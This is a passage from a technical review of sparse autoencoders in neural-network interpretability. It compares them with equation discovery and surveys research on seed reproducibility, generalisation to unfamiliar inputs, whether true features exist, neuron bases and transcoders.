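An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many possible ways to describe something real. To study the second possibility, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features that had unrelated directions and another 20 that all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A latent learned for one of the other 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly agreed on the plane. With 20 features in one plane,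 each direction has many others close to it, so SAEs with different seeds can represent the same plane with different sets of directions.

The unstable atoms in GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions found with one seed account well for the unstable atoms found with another. But their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, is about 60% of the activation space, or more than 450 dimensions. Agreement on that many dimensions is much weaker than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial example shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that it produces every unstable latent.

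Identifying a subspace may be enough for some purposes, such as removing a whole group of related features, but it does not justify claiming that the network has a particular feature in that group.

### Does the match do the same thing?

Two latents can have the same atom but be active on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared latents by their effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that convert each patch of an image into a vector. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change.

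| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

These rates are far above chance. None of the pairs passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose atoms stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. But pairs with similar directions did not always have similar effects. In DINOv2's layer 6, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both atoms and encoder weights, and 208 of them failed.

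All five SAEs for that layer left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, so differences in fit can't explain the failures. A researcher also could not use reconstruction error to choose between the SAEs.

Li also tried to reproduce the effect of a latent with several latents from the other SAE. In layer 6, even a weighted combination of all of them raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. If the second SAE had just split the same feature among several latents, this would probably have worked much better. Latents that cover the same subspace may still be active at different times.

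The rates may be low partly because the SAEs were trained on so little data. The DINOv2 SAEs were trained on about a million different vectors, each used about 80 times, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens. Li's results also come only from image networks, so the rates for language models may differ.

### An SAE designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more reproducible by bringing them closer to the classical theory. The restricted isometry property covers every possible combination of atoms, which is too many to check, so they introduced an approximate version that covers only combinations that occur in practice. Each consists of the latents active on one activation together with those active on another. Like the moment matrix in equation discovery, this approximate version depends on the data.

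They proved that if two SAEs have this property and reconstruct almost every activation with a small error, their atoms and codes must be close, apart from order and sign. The difference shrinks to zero as the error does. The theorem also requires varied data. For each latent, two activations must have some chance of sharing that latent and no other, and the strengths of the active latents must vary sufficiently. While formalising the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about the strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

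Their "identifiable SAE" makes three successive changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative strengths, because ordinary SAEs often waste two atoms on opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that discourages overlap between atoms likely to be active together. The third refines each code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

In the table, "atoms" is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from two seeds, and "active latents" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The artificial data contain 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions.

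| | Artificial: atoms | Artificial: active latents | Pythia-160M: atoms | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the final version was almost perfectly reproducible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because the artificial features had both positive and negative strengths, and TopK would need two latents for each. On Pythia-160M, the final version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but was slightly less reproducible than ordinary TopK. The version that changed TopK only by allowing negative strengths was the most reproducible.

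The results for Pythia-160M also show that codes can be less reproducible than dictionaries. Each SAE had 40 active latents per activation. Two ordinary TopK SAEs typically shared only about 23 of these (an overlap of 0.40), even though their matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81. Allowing negative strengths raised the number to about 31.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement is mostly an optimisation problem, although the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations well. The theorem can't settle this, because it guarantees close agreement only for reconstruction errors much smaller than those of real SAEs.

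### Why seeds can agree on the wrong features

If a network has a definite set of true features, two SAEs that each recover all of them must share a latent for every true feature. A latent that appears in only one SAE is therefore either not a true feature or one that the other SAE missed.

SAEs trained from different seeds can share a set of correct latents even when their overall agreement is low. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between seeds was only 0.77 because each SAE used its spare latents differently.

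High agreement between seeds can also be misleading. If every seed finds the absorbed dictionary, which training favours, the seeds agree perfectly but all have the wrong atom for "short". That atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, so it would pass the usual cutoff of 0.7 for a match. The absorbed dictionary can also meet the conditions of Nelson and colleagues' theorem, which would then guarantee agreement on the wrong atoms.

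Training with too few atoms or too few active latents can also produce the same mixtures of features from every seed, just as every resample of a single soliton yields the one-way wave equation.

Song and colleagues found that agreement between seeds was a good guide to whether true features had been recovered, but they tested this on artificial data without such hierarchies. Nelson and colleagues describe reproducibility only as a prerequisite for finding the truth.

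Agreement between SAEs can also come from how the comparison is set up. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. An earlier study had found similar features in SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed contributed to this result.

### A partly reproducible dictionary

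The second failure of equation discovery recurs in SAEs, but it affects some latents much more than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about half the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and these accounted for most of the reconstruction. For many of the rest, the activations and the training method together did not determine which atoms the SAE would learn.

The evidence does not show how much of this is due to strict non-identifiability, where several dictionaries fit the data equally well, and how much is due to training that stops short of the best dictionary. In either case, a researcher with one SAE has no direct evidence that a given latent would appear again. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can provide that evidence, but it does not provide evidence that the latent is a true feature. Whether a unique set of true features exists is a separate question.

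## Do sparse features still work on inputs unlike the training data?

Accurate equations can fail outside the conditions they were fitted to. Researchers look for the same failure in an SAE by checking whether its latents keep their meaning on text that covers a new topic, is in another language, or combines familiar features in ways that never occurred in training. They also run this check after the network itself changes, for instance after further training for chat.

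### Familiar features in new combinations

Suppose again that three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with at most two active at once. The training data contain f₁ with f₂ and f₂ with f₃, but never f₁ with f₃. The task is to tell whether the strength of f₁ is above 0.5.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. To be right on all the training data, the probe must have a weighted sum of 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. Because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, the sum for f₃ must be −1. This causes no errors in training, where f₃ never occurs with f₁. But if f₁ has a strength of 0.8 and f₃ a strength of 0.6, the sum is 0.2 and the probe wrongly outputs no. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right on all the pairs that occur in training but on only 62.5% of the new ones.

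Someone who knows all three directions can still recover both strengths exactly from the activation, because only f₁ and f₃ together produce activations between their two directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs can do the same. In their own three-feature example, an SAE trained on two of the pairs encoded the third incorrectly. A larger encoder became almost perfect on the training pairs, but it encoded activations from the third pair as if they came from the other two. No training activations fell in the third pair's region, so the training data did not determine what the encoder should do there. Similarly, data from a trajectory that settles on a loop can leave parts of an equation undetermined.

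The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 features, with 10 active at a time. One chosen feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test.

Either the dictionary or the encoder could cause a failure on unfamiliar inputs. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with an iterative search for the code that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The search starts afresh for each activation, so it does not depend on which combinations occurred in training. They also trained a dictionary by a classical method, which alternates between searching for codes and adjusting the atoms. The table gives the correlation between the codes and the true strengths in tests with 100 features.

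| Dictionary | Source of the codes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Search | about 0.95 |
| Classical method | Search | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| SAE (except TopK) | Encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| SAE (except TopK) | Search | 0.15 to 0.4 |

A classifier using codes computed with the true dictionary was right about 97% of the time on unfamiliar combinations, regardless of the number of features. The task is therefore solvable, but replacing the SAE's encoder does not solve it, mainly because the atoms in the SAE's dictionary pointed in the wrong directions.

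TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and the search reached a correlation of 0.87 with them. But only about half of the latents its own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was the larger problem in this case.

The SAEs' codes also matched the true strengths poorly on familiar combinations, so much of the damage was not specific to new ones. More training data did not fix this. With 100 features, the classical method's correlation on familiar combinations rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 activations, but the TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000.

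The results for thousands of features are less informative. At 5,000 features, every learned dictionary was poor, including TopK's and the classical one. But these tests used only 5,000 training activations, so a typical feature occurred about ten times. In a different set-up, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered nearly all of 3,200 equally common features, so having thousands of features does not necessarily make it fail.

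### How many dimensions the features need

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate how many dimensions an activation needs for its features to be recoverable. With m features, of which k are active at once, a nonlinear method such as the search needs roughly

k ln(m/k)

dimensions if the directions are suitably random, which makes the restricted isometry property likely to hold. A linear method needs roughly

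(k²/ln k) ln(m/k)

For a million features with 100 active, these formulas give about 920 dimensions for the search and about 20,000 for linear probes. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for the search but not for the probes.

Both formulas leave out an unknown constant factor. In the simulations, this factor was about 2 for nonlinear recovery, which raises 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096. For linear recovery, the factor depends on how much error is acceptable. The number of features in a language model is also unknown.

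Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only test real language models on inputs like the training data, because no public data set withholds known combinations of concepts. They trained classifiers for eight text-classification tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8% with codes from the classical method, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, all three were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The classical method is therefore practical on real activations, but these results don't show whether it also works better on unseen combinations in real models.

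### SAE-based classifiers on unfamiliar text

Other researchers have tested SAEs on real text that differs from the training data in topic, language or style. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained standard classifiers on a language model's activations and another classifier on the SAE latents that differed most between the two classes. They expected the latents to help on difficult data.

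For eight of the tasks, they changed the test data by translating some texts, altering names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and using harder versions of a grammar task and a logic task. Linear probes generally did better than the SAE-based classifiers on the changed data. But the SAE-based classifiers rarely beat the linear probes on unchanged data either, so their poor results partly reflect a general weakness.

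In one case, a latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French text, its AUC fell to 0.64. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

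They also tested whether the SAE-based classifiers relied on latents that matched the training data by accident. Removing the latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, much less than it had fallen when the test data changed.

The "living room" latent may still be a true feature. A network could have one feature for the English phrase and another for the idea in any language. In that case the latent is correct, and only its description is too broad.

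Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a task of more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in prompts. Their test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts and included new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. No single latent from the original SAEs fit even the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 latents worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did somewhat worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

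The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts, so testing only on familiar ones would not have revealed the loss.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. The SAE may lack some necessary atoms or have learned distorted ones. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse classifier. The comparison also understates the SAEs' usefulness, because the team had inspected their latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as question marks that appeared only in harmless ones.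 The team removed these differences before training, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

Linear probes do not always transfer well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a passage contains the answer to a question, then tested them on other kinds of unanswerable question. On data like the training data, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. A few of the top latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the top latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Other latents in the same SAE worked for some of the new question types, but the usual selection method missed them because it used only the original data.

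Linear probes fail on new combinations in the plane example, but in Smith and colleagues' test a linear probe was nearly perfect on new prompts. Features in real networks may overlap less than they do in the plane. The new prompts may also have lacked the kind of combination that misleads a probe.

Results from 2026 have narrowed the gap but not reversed it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that masking during training substantially improved SAE-based classifiers on unfamiliar data, although probes on the raw activations still did better. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that clearly beat older ones on SAEBench's classification tasks but beat them only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 data sets.

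### Latents that miss similar texts

Some latents fail to activate even on texts much like the ones people use to describe them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 texts that activated a latent and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This method doesn't rely on a written description of the latent, which could be wrong.

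They applied the test to an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that were easy to describe, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were poor matches, human raters judged them without knowing which texts were new. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The latents were therefore missing texts they should have detected. One known cause is absorption, as when a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short".

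The 6% may understate the problem because Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They excluded the rest because they were active too rarely or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, so using a wider SAE is not an easy fix.

### Specialised SAEs

SAEs trained on a single field have produced more encouraging results. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance on medical text than general-purpose SAEs did. They also had latents for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas many latents in the general-purpose SAEs responded to common words such as "often".

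Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite O'Neill and colleagues' work as an example of more stable transfer, but O'Neill's team trained and tested its SAEs on the same kind of text. The team's results show the benefit of matching the training data to the task, much like fitting an equation to data from the conditions where it will be used.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on one collection of clinical questions and passages, then tested them on five others. The SAEs were meant to help a search program match medical questions with relevant passages. They were trained to reconstruct embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, and to give similar codes to a question and a passage that answers it. For comparison, Bouchacourt and Brison also trained a dense version of the model, in which many more units could be active.

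The dense version did best on the training collection's test questions. For one embedding model, it raised a standard search score from 53 to 62 out of 100. Sparse versions with at least 128 active latents scored at least 94% as high as the dense version. The sparse versions lost less performance than the dense one on the other collections, especially those least like the training collection. Limiting the number of active latents seems to have reduced overfitting, as removing unnecessary terms from an equation does.

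This is evidence that sparsity can help with unfamiliar data, but the conditions were favourable. All the collections were medical, and the training used labels marking which passages were relevant, whereas an ordinary SAE learns only to reconstruct its input. Good search results also don't show that the latents are true features, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs detected concepts nearly as well as normal ones.

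### Changed networks

Training a new SAE takes a lot of compute, so people would like to reuse one after modifying a network. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested this after pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. On the original Gemma 3 1B, an SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. This rose to 2.4% after researchers removed half the weights with Wanda, which considers each weight's inputs as well as its size. When they simply removed the smallest weights, it rose to 7.7%, and the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

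*DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, except at the deepest layer tested.

An old dictionary can therefore still fit a modified network. But both results concern how well the SAE preserves the activations or the network's predictions, and a good overall fit does not guarantee that each latent has kept its meaning.

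### How far the third failure recurs

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) proved in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a rule depending on only a few features still works on new data if the old and new data overlap enough on those features, however much they differ on others. In the plane example, the rule that f₁ must exceed 0.5 depends only on f₁, which has the same range of strengths in both sets of data, so the rule also works for unfamiliar pairs. But the theorem assumes that the features are given, and an SAE has to learn them.

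Of the three causes of failed extrapolation in equations, wrong terms have the closest counterpart in SAEs. A dictionary with wrong atoms can reconstruct familiar activations and still misrepresent new combinations. A new regime also has a counterpart, because a feature that never occurred in training is unlikely to have an atom, just as readings from liquid water contain no information about boiling. This may be why further training on chat data helped Smith and colleagues' SAEs. Slightly inexact constants probably matter less, since nobody runs an SAE forward in time, so small errors don't accumulate in the same way. SAEs can also fail in a way that equations can't, because the encoder can activate the wrong latents for an unfamiliar input even when the atoms are nearly right.

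The third failure recurs in SAEs, but not in every case. The clearest demonstration is in artificial data, where the true features are known and a better dictionary solves the problem. On real text, SAE-based classifiers have usually handled unfamiliar inputs less well than linear probes, but the results vary by task, and the medical search experiment found the opposite. These tests don't show whether the cause is a wrong atom, a missing one, a poor encoder or a description that was too broad. Researchers have not yet tested SAEs on unseen combinations of known concepts in a language model, so we don't know how often that failure occurs in practice.

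## Is there a true set of features for a dictionary to find?

An atom can only be wrong if there is a correct answer to compare it with. In equation discovery, there is rarely any doubt that one exists. Gravity and drag acted on the balls in Vancouver whatever equation a program returned, and researchers can test the program on simulated balls whose law they chose. Physics does have more than one level of description, since a constant acceleration of −9.8 m/s² approximates an inverse-square law, but physicists can derive the constant from the law and say when the approximation holds.

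Researchers know which features are in artificial activations because they put them there, but they have no such list for a language model. They also disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word can mean a neuron, a direction or a component of a circuit, and that this ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Researchers hold at least five views about the standard a dictionary should meet.

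### A definite set of directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. An SAE's atoms can be the network's features only if something close to the strong form is true, because the SAE has to build everything in an activation out of directions.

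The evidence for the weak form is good. The survey cites a result that linear probes could recover the board from the activations of a network trained on Othello moves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), randomly chosen SAE latents from Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to describe on average than randomly chosen neurons, and 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. There is also reason to expect features to lie along directions, because networks mostly multiply by matrices and add, and these operations can easily use such features.

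But finding that one feature is a direction doesn't show that all features are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that every feature is a direction "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Researchers also disagree about what the hypothesis means. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), some mean only that each feature has its own direction, while others also require that features add and scale like vectors. A direction that stores a coordinate, such as a city's latitude, may meet the first requirement but not the second.

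### No single right size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding a latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every existing atom. Such latents supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Squared error was higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one.

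"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the atoms (decoder directions) of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, to test whether those latents could be divided. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per atom. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

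The parts explained 55% of the variation in the atoms. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the split is far from arbitrary. But the unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size yields a unique and complete dictionary, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. But their evidence is about SAEs, and a network with a definite set of features could have produced it. Suppose the network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn all six features. An SAE with nine can learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active latent per object instead of two. The larger SAE is sparser but further from the network's features. Its latents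 would also split into parts, as the Einstein latent did.

A more direct argument against a single list is that even a correct list of the features a network uses may not work as a dictionary. Suppose later layers respond to "blue", to "square" and, in a special way, to "blue square", whose direction is the sum of the other two. All three then seem to be features. An SAE can write the activation for a blue square as blue plus square or as the combined direction alone, but if all three latents are active at full strength, the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be.

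### Curved features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on texts that differed mainly in one quantity. The activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they moved an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

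An SAE can cover a curve with atoms, but the way it divides the curve may be arbitrary. Suppose a network represents the date as a point on a circle, and an SAE has 12 evenly spaced atoms in that plane, one of them active at a time. If all dates are equally common, the average squared error is 2.3% of the squared radius. Rotating all 12 atoms by the same angle doesn't change the error, so atoms centred on the middle of each month fit as well as atoms centred on the first day. With 24 atoms the error falls to 0.6%, but no number of atoms makes the dictionary the right one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs can slightly lower their training loss by covering a circle with more latents, perhaps at the expense of rarer features.

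Bhalla and colleagues saw similar behaviour in five types of SAE trained on Llama, all with an explained variance above 0.85. Each curve was spread over many more atoms than it had dimensions, and the atoms overlapped. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active one year in ten, while others carried information about the decade. Different SAEs can divide the same curve in different ways, which may account for some of the disagreement between seeds. Changing a single latent can also push the activation off the curve, which may explain why such changes often steer a model badly.

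The smooth change from Wednesday to Thursday is weak evidence for a curve, because fading out one separate direction while fading in another would also produce a smooth change. The order of the days around the loop is better evidence, since seven unrelated directions would not put Wednesday next to Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues chose quantities that vary continuously, so their plots can't show how much of a network's activity is curved. But they also ran a search without labels, which grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not known about, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

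This view still allows a definite set of features, provided that a feature can be a whole curve or surface.

### The network's own neurons

Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers. Each neuron computes a single number from the incoming activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream, the running state that successive layers read and update. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with rotated combinations of them generally changes what the layer computes. The neurons therefore give the layer built-in axes, which the residual stream lacks. They are also part of the original model, so finding them doesn't depend on a second training run.

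Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons looked incoherent. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they had misread the early examples. The best known was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape found in both, while Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99% in the new version.

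Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These estimates depend on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers could reasonably count that as one job or two.

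In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the network may not store each fact in a single neuron, even if individual neurons are interpretable.

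*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart than text on a similar subject.

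A small share of a large model's neurons can still be too many for a person to study. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 open models at the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. A particular behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing which parts of a model cause a behaviour.

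Other work counts against using neurons to explain networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image network AlexNet, principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the prompts used to study it, while safety researchers worry most about situations nobody thought to include.

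### Usefulness instead of truth

People can also judge a dictionary by how useful it is, without deciding whether its features are the true ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by their usefulness. They found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

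Usefulness is easier to measure than truth, and it allows a fair comparison with simpler tools such as linear probes. But some uses require a true description. Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A latent may detect deceptive text very well but play no part in producing it, so an investigator who attributed a deceptive answer to that latent would be wrong about the cause.

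The table shows what would count as a failure on each view.

| Standard for a dictionary | It explains nothing if | Are wrong atoms a failure? | Is it a failure if several dictionaries fit? | Is error on new inputs a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definite set of directions | Its atoms are not those directions | Yes | Yes, since at most one is right | Yes |
| A suitable level of description | It matches the network at no level | Only if they fit no level | Not if each describes a different level | Yes |
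| Curves and surfaces | Its latents can't be grouped into the network's curves | Only if the group misses the curve | Not if they divide the same curve differently | Yes |
| The network's neurons | Nobody can relate it to what the neurons do | Yes | Yes, though the neurons themselves are fixed | Yes, including for descriptions of neurons |
| Usefulness | A simpler method does the job as well | Only if they harm the task | Only if some do the job worse | Yes, if the task includes such inputs |

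Researchers who disagree about what features are can therefore still agree that a dictionary should work on new inputs. They will disagree most about how much it matters when SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different directions. This is a serious problem if there is one right set of directions, but it may be harmless if two SAEs have divided the same curve differently.

### A law that is already known

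Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over physicists, who see only the effects of a law. A network's weights specify exactly how each layer turns its input into its output, and researchers can record every activation, change any part and run the network on any input they like. They still lack a description short enough to understand, but they can compare any proposed description with the computation itself.

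An SAE fitted only to activations doesn't use this standard. Suppose two networks produce the same activations (x₁, x₂) at some layer. The next layer of the first network computes

ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ − 1)

and the next layer of the second computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first network uses the two numbers separately, and the second uses their sum and difference. SAEs trained on these activations from the same seed would still be identical, because their training doesn't use the later weights.

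*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related point that later layers can discard a distinction visible in a layer's activations, so a feature found there may have no influence on the output. Researchers can check this by switching a latent off, but only after training has fixed the atoms. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that explain the network's computation. Claims near the stronger end require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect.

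A transcoder comes closer to a law because it learns what a layer does. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes it as a variant of the autoencoder that usually reproduces an MLP layer's output from its input. In its simplest form, it computes a sparse code z and the sum Dz + c just as an SAE does, but the sum has to match the layer's output instead of x. Training therefore reduces

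‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The network adds the layer's output to the residual stream, so a transcoder uses the network's current state to predict how that state will change. Sparse identification likewise predicts a rate of change from a state. The learned units z take the place of the candidate library, and D takes the place of the coefficients. The transcoder's targets are exact, whereas equation discovery often has to estimate rates of change from noisy measurements.

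Transcoders can still fail in the ways that equations do. Consider a layer that computes |x| with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If every training input is positive, a transcoder with the single unit ReLU(x) matches the layer exactly on the training data. But at x = −1 it outputs 0, while the layer outputs 1. A researcher can find this error by feeding −1 to the layer, whereas a physicist might have to wait years for the equivalent measurement. The error matters only if the earlier layers can produce negative inputs, which has to be checked separately. Errors can also build up when transcoders replace several layers in a row, as nuppal does with GPT-2, because each transcoder's errors affect the next one's input. The same thing happens when an inexact equation is simulated forward in time.

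Even a perfect match between inputs and outputs doesn't determine the parts. For every x,

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = 2ReLU(x) − x

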